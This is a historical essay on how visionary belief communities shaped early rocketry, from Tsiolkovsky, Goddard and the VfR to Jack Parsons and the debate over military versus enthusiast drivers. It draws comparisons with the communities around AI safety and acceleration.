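# How visionary belief communities shaped early rocketry, and what that suggests for AI safety

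## The early rocket enthusiasts and the AI communities compared with them

Modern rocketry began with people who wanted to travel to other planets. From 1903, teachers, students, engineers and science-fiction writers in a handful of countries worked on rockets, before most governments, firms or universities took the idea seriously. They had little money, and many believed that humanity's future lay in space. By 1945 the German army had employed several members of these amateur groups to build a weapon, the V-2, which was the first large liquid-fuel rocket. Former members later helped lead the American and Soviet space programmes.

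Artificial intelligence (AI) also has communities built around visionary beliefs. Some formed around the fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, others around the hope that it will solve humanity's problems if nobody slows it down. The groups that fear AI formed well before the systems they worry about existed, much as the first spaceflight societies formed decades before spaceflight, which makes early rocketry a useful comparison.

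### Three pioneers and the societies that followed

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a deaf schoolteacher in the Russian town of Kaluga, published the first of the founding papers in 1903. He proposed burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, which releases far more energy than gunpowder, and later wrote about the food and suits space travellers would need. He also held a mystical philosophy of the cosmos. Few people read him. In *Prelude to the Space Age*, the standard history of the rocket societies, Winter (1983) reports that only about 7,500 copies of his rocket writings appeared in thirty years, and found no translations of them in the bibliographies of the period.

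Robert Goddard, a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts, turned to liquid fuel after concluding by 1908 that cannons, magnets, flywheels and solid fuels could not carry a payload into space with the technology of the day (Launius and Coopersmith, 2025, *The origins of liquid-fueled rockets*). The Smithsonian Institution gave him a $5,000 grant for experiments and in 1919 published his study *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*. The study dealt mainly with solid-fuel rockets, but Goddard added that a rocket might carry flash powder to the Moon and explode it there. On 16 March 1926 he flew the world's first liquid-fuel rocket, which climbed 41 feet and landed in a cabbage patch after two and a half seconds. He kept most of his later work secret.

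The third pioneer, Hermann Oberth, came from Transylvania. His examiners rejected his doctoral dissertation on liquid-fuel rockets in 1922, and the following year he found a small press to print it as *Die Rakete zu den Planetenräumen* (The Rocket into Planetary Space) (Teitel, 2015, *Breaking the Chains of Gravity*). Winter regards this as the pivotal book. Oberth wrote about crewed spaceships, and he turned spaceflight into a set of engineering problems that readers could start working on.

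The three men did their theoretical work separately, but news of it crossed borders. Siddiqi (2004), in *Deep Impact*, used Russian archives to trace one case. In October 1923 the newspaper *Izvestiia* reported on Oberth's book and mentioned Goddard. Tsiolkovsky was bitter that foreigners were getting the credit, and within weeks he reprinted his 1903 paper with the help of friends. By spring 1924 Moscow had a Society for the Study of Interplanetary Communications, possibly the world's first organisation devoted to space travel. Winter's breakdown of its 121 members includes 53 students and only five scientists and inventors. The society had folded by the end of 1924.

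A more durable group began in a tavern in Breslau on 5 July 1927, when about ten people founded the Verein für Raumschiffahrt (Society for Space Travel), or VfR. One of its slogans was "Help create the spaceship!" Within a year it had 500 members, and by September 1929 it had 870. From 1930 the VfR tested liquid-fuel rockets near Berlin, at a site its members called the Raketenflugplatz (rocket airfield), where the young Wernher von Braun learned the basics. The German army then invited von Braun to write his graduate thesis at its proving ground, and work at the Raketenflugplatz stopped in the winter of 1933–34, according to daviddarling.info's *Verein für Raumschiffahrt*. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission blames the VfR's collapse on a lack of money and the Nazi government's opposition to private experiments, among other causes.

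Other countries had societies of their own by then:

- **United States.** The staff of a science-fiction magazine, *Science Wonder Stories*, launched the American Interplanetary Society in 1930. Its first president, David Lasser, wrote the first English non-fiction book on human spaceflight by rocket, as Ciancone (2022), in *A Bibliographical Review of Spaceflight*, notes. Engineers gradually replaced the writers, and the society became the American Rocket Society.
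- **Soviet Union.** Two Groups for the Study of Reaction Motion, known by the Russian initials GIRD, formed in Moscow and Leningrad in the early 1930s. The Moscow group flew its first rocket in 1933. One of its founders, Sergei Korolev, later became chief designer of the Soviet space programme.
- **Britain.** Enthusiasts in Liverpool founded the British Interplanetary Society in October 1933. The authorities read the Explosives Act of 1875 as a ban on private rocket experiments, so the members confined themselves largely to theory, design and publicity, as Michaud explains.

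Frank Malina followed the American society's work from a distance and in 1936 helped start a research team at the California Institute of Technology. The team, called the GALCIT group after the institute's aeronautical laboratory, became the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In Germany, von Braun's army programme produced the V-2. Lienhard points out that V-2s were falling on English civilians by 1944, fourteen years after von Braun was photographed beside Oberth at eighteen. After the war, von Braun and other VfR veterans moved to the United States. The sociologist William Sims Bainbridge later argued that the enthusiasts had taken a "military detour", using weapons money to build the rockets they wanted for space.

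### Belief communities and the religious comparison

A belief community is a network of people who share a conviction about humanity's future and organise to bring that future about or to prevent it. The VfR and the Moscow society were both belief communities. Such a community is quasi-religious if it does for its members what a religion does, even if none of them believes in anything supernatural: it promises salvation or warns of doom, has revered founders and texts, and draws a devotion that ordinary rewards would not explain.

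Scholars call this kind of definition functional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* contrasts it with substantive definitions, which require belief in a particular kind of reality. The anthropologist Edward Tylor, for example, required at least "belief in spiritual beings". Functional definitions include Émile Durkheim's, which counts any system of practices that unites people in one moral community, and Paul Tillich's, which counts whatever dominant concern organises a person's values.

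Some of the rocket enthusiasts fit the functional description well, but many members of the rocket societies did not share their quasi-religious outlook. Franz von Hoefft, a chemist who founded an Austrian society in 1926, wrote that he saw the spaceship as humanity's salvation and "the only justification of humanity and its culture". Winter writes that the science-fiction writers who first joined the American society saw themselves as "messiahs of a new technology and a new age", though the word "messiahs" is Winter's, chosen half a century later. Winter also concluded from the same interviews that most rocket pioneers of the 1930s were engineers or inventors who liked hard technical problems and each other's company, and who often described the societies as "fun". Space travel may not have attracted them much.

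Roger Launius, formerly NASA's chief historian, has made the fullest case for comparing support for human spaceflight to a religion, in a 2013 article and in the interview The Planetary Society's *Is Human Spaceflight a Religion?* (2024). He started with the criteria the American tax authority uses to decide whether a group counts as a religion, and found a close match. The central doctrine is the salvation of the species rather than the individual soul. It holds that life on Earth will certainly end, so humanity must settle other worlds or die out. Launius also identifies sacred texts, rituals, a strong sense of who belongs, and an attention to the sublime. In his comparison, astronauts are apostles, and martyrs when they die, while the villains include President Nixon, who cut back human spaceflight after the Moon landings. Rocket launches bind the crowds that watch them, and Launius likens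 the suiting-up scene in the film *Apollo 13* to priests putting on vestments before mass.

Most of this evidence comes from the NASA era. Before 1945 there were no astronauts to revere and no launches on NASA's scale to watch, so for the early societies the argument rests mainly on the salvation doctrine and the reverence for founders. Launius finds that doctrine as early as Goddard, who wrote about the need to leave the planet and traced his calling to a vision he had as a boy while up in a cherry tree.

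Launius also uses the idea to explain why NASA's share of the federal budget has held fairly steady since the early 1970s, even though roughly 30% of Americans tell pollsters that the country spends too little on space and another 30% that it spends too much. He argues that a sense of higher purpose protects NASA's share. That may be so, but jobs and contracts could also keep it steady, and the polls are consistent with either explanation.

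The salvation doctrine rests only partly on faith. Its premise that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable is ordinary astronomy. Launius, quoted in Anthropology News, has nevertheless called such statements "statements of faith predicated on no knowledge whatsoever". In *Space colonization, faith, and Pascal's Wager*, the space advocate Engdahl accepts this and replies that the belief that human extinction would be a tragedy rests on faith too. The reply treats a forecast and a value as the same kind of claim. Biology and engineering can partly answer whether settlements on other worlds could keep humanity going, but not whether humanity's survival matters.

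A more basic objection is that almost any committed movement fits a list like Launius's. Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015), by the blogger Scott Alexander, applies the same method to investing, medicine and not stepping in front of buses. It describes the last of these as having a commandment, a ritual (looking both ways), priests (crossing guards) and a terrible punishment for sinners. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account of definitions explains why this works. Functional definitions of religion can include Marxism, nationalism, capitalism and the following of celebrities, so when someone uses one to show that religion is universal, the result is only "a product of one's definition". Launius also concedes that spaceflight may not be unique, citing the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, as another case of people drawn by a higher purpose.

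Alexander still thinks the comparison with religion has some substance. Environmentalism seems to him more religious than gun control, because people build friendships, art and a whole outlook around environmentalism but hardly ever around gun control. This is a difference of degree that an observer can check. "Quasi-religious" is worth using only in this sense, to describe how much of their life and hope a person has built around a conviction. Alexander objects to the word "religion" on its own because it implies blind faith and magical thinking before anyone has looked at the evidence, and he proposes "belief-based community" as a fairer name.

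### The communities around AI

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent harm from AI. Three overlapping movements strongly influenced the part concerned with catastrophe. Shazeda Ahmed, describing research in progress with colleagues at Princeton, argues that these movements have merged into an "AI safety epistemic community". She says this community sustains itself through career advice, web forums, forecasting, technical research and prize competitions. Many people now work on AI safety without belonging to any of the three movements.

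*Effective altruism* is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its members first argued that the interests of people far away should count as much as those of people nearby, and measured what charities achieve. Mosquito nets turned out to save more lives than many grander schemes. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) describes how some of the movement's leading philosophers later turned to larger ambitions. Effective altruists who work on AI fear that an advanced system could turn against its makers, and put money and careers into "aligning" such systems with human interests.

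*Longtermism*, which grew out of effective altruism, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Its best-known philosophers are Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. If humanity spreads to the stars, or people live as digital copies, there might be quadrillions of descendants. With one quadrillion lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives in expectation. Longtermists therefore care about advanced AI mainly because it could secure that future or prevent it. The argument assumes that possible people count morally as much as living ones, and that someone can detect so small a change in risk.

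The *rationalist community* grew up around websites such as LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and Alexander's Slate Star Codex, where people practised reasoning with tools such as Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. Many rationalists adopted the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity", in which a machine smarter than people would repeatedly improve itself and the human condition could change very fast. They expect this to end in enormous abundance or in extinction, depending on whether anyone first learns to control such a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the community's most prominent figure, was at first optimistic about the outcome but has become pessimistic.

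*Effective accelerationism* (e/acc) holds that faster technological progress, above all in AI, is good and that nobody should restrain it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists some of its main arguments: everything good comes from growth, free markets organise a technological society best, human wants have no limit, and intelligence and energy use should increase each other without end. Its supporters expect advanced AI to solve global problems, and they see restraint as the danger. O'Neill and colleagues are critics who want economies to stop pursuing growth. Farrell is a critic of the other three movements and was reviewing a book by Adam Becker that attacks them, so the descriptions of all four movements above come from critics.

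Many members reject the religious label. Rationalists have also discussed among themselves the danger of becoming a cult. Yudkowsky wrote that every cause tends to become a cult. Alexander answered that every cause tends to become a community, but admitted that people whose friendships depend on a belief may take evidence against it as an attack on who they are. The outside critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group these movements with several others under the acronym TESCREAL, arguing that the ideologies have common roots.

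### Being right and having an effect

Early rocketry shows that whether a belief community is right about the future is a separate question from how much it changes. Tsiolkovsky chose an excellent fuel in 1903 but had almost no influence outside Russia for twenty years. In the spring of 1924, Soviet newspapers announced that Goddard was about to fire a rocket at the Moon, and one writer gave the date as 4 July. Goddard had no such rocket, and his 41-foot flight was still two years away. Yet according to Siddiqi, Fridrikh Tsander, the engineer behind the Moscow society, recalled that the excitement over Goddard had made it possible to organise the society. That October, a lecture on the supposed launch drew such a large crowd that Moscow sent mounted militia to control it.

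Farrell keeps the same two questions apart for AI. He agrees with Becker that the visions of technological salvation are likely to mislead, but allows that the first breakthroughs might never have happened without them. He draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who argued that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove the hard work and saving that gave modern capitalism its start. Weber's argument doesn't depend on whether the Calvinists' beliefs about damnation were true. Farrell leaves the parallel open with a "perhaps not", and settling it would take evidence about what other people would have built, and how soon, if the believers had never organised.

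## Whether mystical belief shaped the work of Tsiolkovsky, the Soviet engineers and Jack Parsons

A popular account traces the Soviet space programme to Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903 and taught that humanity must raise the dead and settle them in space. In this account, he passed the idea to the young Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the space rocket to fulfil it, and Soviet engineers then built what Tsiolkovsky had imagined. The film-maker George Carey wrote in 2011 that Fedorov "set Russians on course" for Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, the first by a human in space. Americans tell a similar story about Jack Parsons, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and also led an occult lodge.

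Tsiolkovsky and Parsons were mystics, but that does not show that mysticism produced rockets. Their beliefs would have to have come before their rocket work, or at least changed its course. For mysticism to explain the space age more broadly, the engineers who built the later rockets would also have to have shared it. In a chapter of *Science, Religion and Communism in Cold War Europe* (2016), Siddiqi looked for these connections in the Russian case and found most of them missing.

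### Fedorov's common task and Tsiolkovsky's cosmic philosophy

Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian who saw Christianity as above all a religion of resurrection. He concluded that humanity had a duty, which he called the "common task", to imitate Christ by raising the dead bodily with the help of science. People would have to find and reassemble the scattered particles of the dead until everyone who had ever lived was alive again and nobody was born or died any more.

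The plan required space travel for two reasons. Some of the particles had drifted away from the Earth, and travellers would have to collect them from the Moon, the planets and the stars. The Earth also had no room for all the generations at once, so the resurrected would settle other worlds. Fedorov was thinking of the economist Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population would outgrow the food supply. He also wanted to control the weather and to steer the Earth like a giant ship. For transport he looked to the balloon, an advanced craft in his day, and hoped it would encourage people to find a way into the heavens. He allowed nobody to opt out of the task, and Siddiqi thinks the whole scheme can be read as totalitarian for that reason.

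Tsiolkovsky dealt with death differently, by denying that it happens. He believed that all matter consists of tiny living atoms. An atom in a stone sleeps, without memory or a sense of time. It begins to feel when it becomes part of an animal, and becomes conscious in the brain of an advanced creature. In his view, a human being is a temporary community of atoms, which scatter when the person dies and later form other beings. Since an atom doesn't notice the ages it spends asleep, its separate lives join into what he called one "subjectively uninterrupted and happy life". Tsiolkovsky was therefore both a monist, who believes that everything is made of one substance, and a panpsychist, who believes that all matter has some kind of mind. In *Theorems of Life*, published in English in 2015, he named the three things that matter most to a conscious being: that its life is continuous, has no beginning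 or end, and is blissful. He admitted that life on Earth seems to refute all three, and advised looking at it "from the height of space".

Tsiolkovsky's first reason for leaving the Earth was survival. He thought overpopulation, an asteroid, an explosion in the Earth's core or the death of the Sun could each end human life. He expected people to remake their bodies until they could live in open space on sunlight, and their descendants to eventually lose their bodies and become a form of immortal radiation.

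Tsiolkovsky's philosophy also included a programme of eugenics, which he derived from his theory of atoms. He reasoned that the atoms in a person's body will one day belong to other creatures, so anyone who cares about their own future has a reason to want no unhappy creature to exist anywhere. He concluded that humanity should do away with all animals and most plants, prevent "defective" people from having children, and replace sexual reproduction with artificial fertilisation. In *Ethics, or the Natural Foundations of Morality*, finished in 1918, he wrote that he did not wish to live the life of the "lowest races" and that the good of every atom "requires the extinction also of the lowest races of humanity". Elsewhere he compared the work to a gardener's weeding. Siddiqi connects these passages with the racist and eugenic ideas then fashionable in Europe and America. In *Konstantin Tsiolkovskii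 and the Occult Roots of Soviet Space Travel*, Michael Hagemeister (2012) thinks they owe less to Darwin than to occult writers who speculated about the rise of higher races.

### Whether Fedorov taught Tsiolkovsky

Tsiolkovsky lived in Moscow as a teenager, from 1873 to 1876, and read in the library where Fedorov then worked. Many writers have inferred from this that the two were friends. According to The Space Review, Tsiolkovsky met Fedorov at sixteen and learned his ideas, including those about space flight. Ivanova (2024), in *Влияние идей русского космизма* (The Influence of the Ideas of Russian Cosmism), writes that Fedorov recommended books to the poor student, helped him with money and supported his plans for conquering space.

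Fedorov published nothing under his own name in his lifetime. Two disciples printed 480 copies of the first volume of his *Philosophy of the Common Task* about three years after he died, and a second volume in 1913. They gave both volumes to a small circle of interested intellectuals rather than selling them. So Tsiolkovsky had no book by Fedorov to read before his rocket paper of 1903, and the story of Fedorov's influence depends heavily on the two men's contact in the library.

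The evidence that the two men met is one passage in Tsiolkovsky's autobiography. In the version published in 1939, four years after his death, he says he "met" a library employee who turned out to be the well-known ascetic Fedorov. Siddiqi checked the pencil manuscript of 1934–35 and found that Tsiolkovsky had written "noticed" instead. The published version also contains details missing from the manuscript, where Tsiolkovsky strongly implies that the two never spoke. He mentions Fedorov nowhere else in his writings, published or private. B. N. Vorobev, an early biographer who knew Tsiolkovsky, reported in 1940 that the family said Tsiolkovsky had learned of Fedorov's philosophy from magazine articles as an adult. According to Siddiqi, the legend that Fedorov pointed Tsiolkovsky towards space travel comes from a 1971 newspaper article.

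Siddiqi still thinks it more than likely that Tsiolkovsky learned of the *Common Task*. The journalist Konstantin Altaiskii claimed in the 1960s that Tsiolkovsky had told him so, and dated the discovery to about ten years after the book was published. Even if Altaiskii remembered correctly, Tsiolkovsky discovered the book more than a decade after his rocket paper. Hagemeister adds a philosophical reason to doubt that Tsiolkovsky was a disciple of Fedorov. Fedorov wanted to bring particular dead people back to life, whereas Tsiolkovsky thought that only their atoms lived on and did not regret this.

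In the 1911 part of his rocket study, Tsiolkovsky wrote that the French novelist Jules Verne had sown "the first seeds of the idea". This does not rule out Fedorov's influence, since Verne may have been easier to name in an aeronautical journal than a religious visionary. But from 1914 Tsiolkovsky printed his stranger opinions in booklets at his own expense, and he could have thanked Fedorov in any of them.

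### Whether the philosophy came before the rocket

Tsiolkovsky could have been a mystic without Fedorov's help, and Siddiqi and Hagemeister disagree about whether his mysticism shaped his rocket work. Siddiqi treats the philosophy as a later addition. In his chronology, Tsiolkovsky wrote about airships and then, under Verne's influence, published science fiction about space travel. The rocket paper followed in 1903, with supplements up to 1914. His first philosophical booklet, *Nirvana*, appeared in 1914, and the fullest statement of his system, *Monism of the Universe*, in 1925. On this reading, he supplied most of his reasons for going to space long after he had worked out how to get there. Hagemeister, by contrast, writes that the famous calculations "emanated from this philosophy" and that esoteric teachings of redemption motivated the technical work.

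Hagemeister has good evidence that Tsiolkovsky drew on the occult. Kaluga was Russia's second most important centre of Theosophy, Helena Blavatsky's esoteric movement, and Tsiolkovsky used several Theosophical phrases, such as "cosmic consciousness". He believed in nearly bodiless beings, far more advanced than humans, who read people's thoughts and sent messages through signs in the sky. He said he had seen such signs several times, and in the 1930s he told the writer Viktor Shklovsky that he often talked with angels.

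However, most of the written sources that Hagemeister can date appeared too late to have inspired Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper. The Lotos publishing house in Kaluga published its Theosophical books from 1905 on. Tsiolkovsky's monism resembles that of the German biologist Ernst Haeckel, but his copies of Haeckel's work were Russian editions from 1906 and 1913. Gustav Fechner's book on life after death came out in Russian in 1915. The main exception is Carl du Prel, a Bavarian philosopher who combined Darwinism with the occult and forecast a "cosmic expansion" of human history as the Earth neared its end. His *Philosophy of Mysticism* was available in Russian from 1895. Siddiqi and Hagemeister both see du Prel's influence on Tsiolkovsky, but neither shows when Tsiolkovsky read him.

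Siddiqi's chronology also has a weakness, because it relies on publication dates. Tsiolkovsky's *Существа разных периодов эволюции* (Beings of Different Periods of Evolution), an extract from *Ethics* published in 2024, is dated 1902. In it he already speculates about creatures that live near suns and are made of different kinds of molecules from ours. He was still working on *Ethics* in 1918, so the date may not hold for every page, but it suggests that he was philosophising about cosmic life while he prepared the rocket paper. Hagemeister also quotes a passage from the 1911 part of the rocket study in which Tsiolkovsky says there is "no doubt" that humanity will achieve immortality. According to Ivanova, Tsiolkovsky regarded his rocket theory as a consequence of his philosophy.

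That last statement deserves some weight, though people looking back often see more order in their lives than there was at the time. The philosophy may well have helped keep a poor and isolated schoolteacher working on his calculations. Nobody has shown that it led him to begin them, and the calculations don't depend on it.

### What the Soviet engineers knew

Tsiolkovsky published 68 philosophical works in his lifetime. Together with the unpublished ones, they are far longer than his writings on aeronautics and space. He sent many of the philosophical works to Maxim Gorky, the most famous Soviet writer, but Gorky's opinion of them is unknown. The poet Nikolai Zabolotsky read them eagerly, but objected that immortal atoms would not satisfy a person's wish to live on as an individual.

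Siddiqi looked for the same ideas among the Soviet popular science writers Iakov Perelman and Nikolai Rynin, the theorist Iurii Kondratiuk, and the engineers Tsander, Korolev, Mikhail Tikhonravov and Valentin Glushko, who later designed the engines that put Gagarin into orbit. All of them called Tsiolkovsky a genius and quoted his technical work, and Perelman and Rynin wrote biographies of him, but none of them mentioned the happy atoms. Siddiqi found no evidence that any of them knew of Tsiolkovsky's philosophy, and no sign that Fedorov had inspired any of the leading space activists of the 1920s. Korolev and Glushko did read Perelman, and Glushko credited one of Perelman's books with setting him on the right path.

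Fear could explain why the engineers kept quiet about mystical beliefs, but in the 1920s they had less reason to be afraid than one might expect. The Soviet press openly discussed telepathy and the search for immortality, and when Lenin died in 1924 a group of anarchist artists, the Biocosmists, announced a programme to resurrect him. Yet Siddiqi knows of no published comment on Tsiolkovsky's philosophy from the 1920s or 1930s. He also points out that none of the hundreds of memoirs about the space programme published in the 1990s contains any hint of a mystical motive, though many are harshly critical of the Soviet state. The memoirs are weaker evidence than they seem, because Tsander died in 1933 and Korolev in 1966, before either could write so freely.

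Tikhonravov, one of the senior designers of the space programme, did refer to the philosophy in 1970. In a footnote to a lecture on Tsiolkovsky's ideas about the future, he explained that Tsiolkovsky's reasons for settling space were in "some unpublished manuscripts". In fact Tsiolkovsky had published many of them decades before, in booklets that Tikhonravov apparently did not know.

Defenders of the mystical account have two main replies. *A Philosophical Insight of Soviet Space Conquest*, an essay critical of Siddiqi, argues that science fiction cannot explain why Russians worked on space rockets, since France had Verne and its engineers did not follow him. The essay attributes the work to a Russian philosophical tradition, dating back to the 1830s, of mastering nature for everyone's benefit. But Goddard and Oberth arrived at the liquid-fuel space rocket outside that tradition, in Massachusetts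 and Transylvania. The essay also concedes that Soviet rocket engineers "can hardly" be said to have read the philosophy, except perhaps Tsander, who exchanged many letters with Tsiolkovsky. Tsander may therefore have known Tsiolkovsky's views on atoms and immortality, but the letters do not show that he adopted them.

The other reply comes from a book by Korolev's daughter, which Ivanova quotes. In it, Korolev recalls that he wanted to design aeroplanes when he visited Tsiolkovsky as a young man. Tsiolkovsky's faith in space travel astonished him, and he left with a single thought, "to build rockets and fly on them". If the recollection is accurate, the meeting changed his life. But the faith Korolev describes is a belief that space travel was possible. He mentions neither immortality nor the perfection of the species, and he told his mother that Tsiolkovsky had a wonderful idea but was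 a great dreamer.

The engineers did share a conviction about humanity's future in space. Tsander used to urge on his Moscow team with the cry "Forward to Mars!" People could believe fervently in spaceflight without any doctrine about the souls of atoms, so evidence against the engineers having inherited mystical beliefs is not evidence against the influence of a belief community.

Siddiqi had earlier given mysticism a larger role. In his 2008 essay *Imagining the Cosmos*, he traced the Soviet enthusiasm for space in the 1920s to a utopian faith in technology and "the mystical occult tradition of Cosmism", and wrote that space activists used both to win over the public. The change is partly due to a difference in subject, since in 2008 he was writing about newspapers, films, paintings and amateur societies, and in 2016 he was mainly asking what had motivated the engineers. But in 2016 he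 also denied that the activists of the 1920s had drawn on Fedorov, and he concluded that mystical ideas had accompanied the Soviet move into space without inspiring it. The later position is better supported because he looked for evidence that particular people had read particular texts, and similar language can arise among people who haven't read the same texts.

The name "Russian Cosmism" has made the connection look stronger than it was. It came into use around 1970, and one of its first appearances was in an encyclopaedia article on the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky. Philosophers then applied it to Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, Vernadsky and others who had written about humanity and the cosmos, although Vernadsky had probably never heard of Fedorov. The literature on Cosmism grew enormously in the 1990s, and Russian nationalists took up the idea, as did transhumanists, who hope to take human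 life beyond its present form. Hagemeister, who credits occult belief with much more influence than Siddiqi does, agrees with him on this point and calls Cosmism a typical "invention of a tradition".

Hagemeister also notes that several founders of rocketry outside Russia had occult interests. Oberth published a tract on research and the next world in 1932, and Max Valier, an Austrian who developed rocket engines, published an *Occult Doctrine of the Universe* in 1922. Hagemeister suggests that mystics were drawn to spaceflight because people had long pictured heaven as the home of gods and the blessed, but he admits that he is speculating. He also says that a magical understanding of science was widespread at the time. If so, a few rocket pioneers would have shared it whether or not it influenced their work. To show a connection specific to rocketry, a historian would have to compare them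 with people who worked on aircraft or radio in the same years.

### Jack Parsons and Thelema

Parsons's rocketry came before his adult religion. He was born in 1914, read science-fiction magazines as a boy in Pasadena, and built gunpowder rockets in the back garden with his friend Ed Forman. He learned about explosives at a powder company. In 1935 he and Forman met Frank Malina, and on 31 October 1936 the GALCIT group ran its first official test, burning methyl alcohol with oxygen. The California Tech's *Jack Parsons* dates his introduction to Thelema to 1939. Thelema, the religion of the English occultist Aleister Crowley, had the creed "Do What Thou Wilt", and its members believed that sexual rituals could raise them to a higher consciousness.

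Parsons's interest in magic in general may have been as old as his interest in rockets. According to the same article, he recited incantations to the devil at bedtime as a boy, a practice he had picked up from magazines. So the dates rule out Thelema as the reason he took up rocketry, but both interests could still have had a common source. His biographer George Pendle, who wrote Vice's *The Occult Rocket Scientist Who Conjured Spirits with L. Ron Hubbard*, holds roughly this view. He thinks rockets and magic both attracted Parsons because respectable people dismissed them as impossible.

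After 1939 Parsons's religion and rocketry overlapped. He chanted Crowley's "Hymn to Pan" before he ignited his rockets. In the same period he had his most important technical idea, which was to mix asphalt with a perchlorate, the chemical that supplies oxygen, to make a solid fuel that workers could pour into a motor. The surviving account of that idea doesn't involve religion, although the timing would allow a religious inspiration. Malina's son Roger told Pasadena Now (2022) that Parsons saw workmen pouring tar on a roof and realised that it was liquid carbon that would set hard. Parsons did connect his two careers in a letter to a fellow occultist about three years before he died. He wrote that if he had had the genius to found the field of jet propulsion, "I should also be able to apply this genius in the magical field". He was drawing confidence in his magic from his success with rockets,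 whereas the popular story is that his magic shaped his rocketry.

The religion probably affected Parsons's career more than his engineering. He became head of its West Coast lodge, gave it most of his salary, moved it into his mansion and invited secretaries from work to its gatherings. Erik Conway, the historian of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, told Pasadena Now that the sexual rituals "helped drive Parsons out of the realm of the acceptable" at Aerojet, the company Parsons and his colleagues had founded to sell rockets to the military. When General Tire bought control of Aerojet in 1944, Parsons came under pressure to sell his shares and took $11,000 for a stake that had cost him $250. Pendle dates his departure to 1943 and mentions an offer of $20,000.

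Religion was only one of several reasons Parsons was pushed out of the company. He came to work late and dishevelled, fought mock duels with Forman on the test range, and blew up a whole batch of fuel that a senior colleague, Fritz Zwicky, wanted him to use. Forman was pushed out along with him. By then the company had changed from a group of amateurs into a military supplier, and it would have had less patience with both men whatever they believed.

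Outside rocketry, Parsons became more absorbed in magic. In 1946 he and L. Ron Hubbard, a science-fiction writer who later founded Scientology, spent weeks on rituals meant to bring a goddess to Earth. Hubbard then left with Parsons's girlfriend and about $20,000 of his money.

Parsons went back to working on missiles, but the authorities withdrew his security clearance, and in 1948 he told the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán that he did not know why. Pendle mentions accusations about communist friends and what the FBI called a "love-cult". Parsons got the clearance back and took a job at Hughes Aircraft. In September 1950 he asked a secretary there to copy 17 reports that he had helped to write, some of them still classified, for a proposal to develop rockets for Israel. She alerted the company, which called the FBI. A federal prosecutor declined to charge him, but a review board took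 away his clearance for good in January 1952. His attempt to have classified reports copied is enough to explain that decision, whatever the board thought of his religion.

Parsons ended up making small explosive charges for Hollywood films. On 17 June 1952 an explosion in his home laboratory in Pasadena fatally injured him, and he died soon afterwards, aged 37. The police concluded that he had been mixing fulminate of mercury, a very sensitive explosive, in a coffee can. Others have suspected suicide or murder, and nobody has settled the question.

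Malina worked with Parsons for years but took no part in his religion. When Malina's wife described a costumed party at the mansion, he rolled his eyes and said, "Jack is into all kinds of things." Malina stayed after Parsons left, and in 1945 he oversaw the WAC Corporal, the first American rocket to reach extreme altitudes. In both Pasadena and the Soviet Union, historians can document mysticism only in a founder, and nobody has shown that either founder passed it on to the people who built the rockets that followed.

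## Whether enthusiasts or armies brought about the large rocket

The engineers seem to have known nothing of Tsiolkovsky's happy atoms, but many of them badly wanted to fly in space, and that wish may have had a large effect. The V-2 weighed almost 13 tonnes when fuelled and could hit targets 320 kilometres away. Only a state could pay for such a machine, and the German army did, but the engineer who led its development came from the VfR and hoped to build spaceships. Bainbridge argues that a movement of enthusiasts like him brought about the space age. The historians Michael Neufeld and Walter McDougall put more weight on what the German army and the Soviet state wanted.

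### Bainbridge's theory

Bainbridge first made the argument in a Harvard dissertation, which he published in 1976 as *The Spaceflight Revolution*. Bainbridge (2002), in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited*, describes four levels at which people coordinate what they do, and matches each to a stage in the history of spaceflight:

1. In *parallel behaviour*, people do much the same thing for similar reasons without influencing each other. Tsiolkovsky, Goddard and the young Oberth are his examples.
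2. In *collective behaviour*, people influence each other informally, as they do in a fad or a panic. Publications spread the pioneers' ideas across borders, and enthusiasts used them to find others who felt the same way.
3. A *social movement* has formal organisations. Bainbridge sees the founding of the societies in Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain as the turning point.
4. An *institution* is an established part of society, such as a government agency. It absorbs a successful movement or takes it over, and the early enthusiasm then gets stuck in bureaucracy.

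The movement reached the fourth stage through the military detour. In Bainbridge's account, "shrewd and dynamic entrepreneurs", above all von Braun in Germany and Korolev in the Soviet Union, won their governments' support through weapons projects. The word "detour" implies that the enthusiasts used the armies to pursue their own goal, but the reverse may be true.

The theory also implies that, without the movement, ordinary military, commercial and scientific motives would not have produced space rockets so soon. In *Reaching for the High Frontier*, a study of American space groups, Michaud (1986) reports that Bainbridge thought only social processes outside the normal market could explain the early work. Bainbridge called the urges behind it "non-economic, impractical, personal, and primitive desires". For the German case, the questions are whether the army would have wanted a large liquid-fuel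 rocket if nobody had dreamed of spaceflight, and whether it could have built one without the enthusiasts' help.

### The historians' account

Neufeld, a curator at the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, summarises his account in an interview, the National WWII Museum's *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019). The Treaty of Versailles had left Germany with a small army, which looked to exotic technologies, including the liquid-fuel rocket, for future weapons. Hitler came to power just after von Braun began working for the army, and rearmament spending paid for the programme's growth. According to a grant summary on Grantome, Neufeld planned to trace the success of Peenemünde, the army's rocket centre on the Baltic coast, to its institutions. He would study how von Braun, his military superior Walter Dornberger and others had built a research empire out of the army,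 universities and companies.

McDougall focuses more on the period after the war. A summary of *The Heavens and the Earth*, his 1985 political history of the space age, describes a "technocracy of politicians" who set national goals and then ordered the techniques and organisations to meet them. A state that can order technology in this way needs engineers more than visionaries. The summary does give the pre-war dreamers a role, though, saying that their ideas and the rivalry between the superpowers together produced the Soviet Union's Sputnik, which in 1957 became the first satellite to orbit the Earth.

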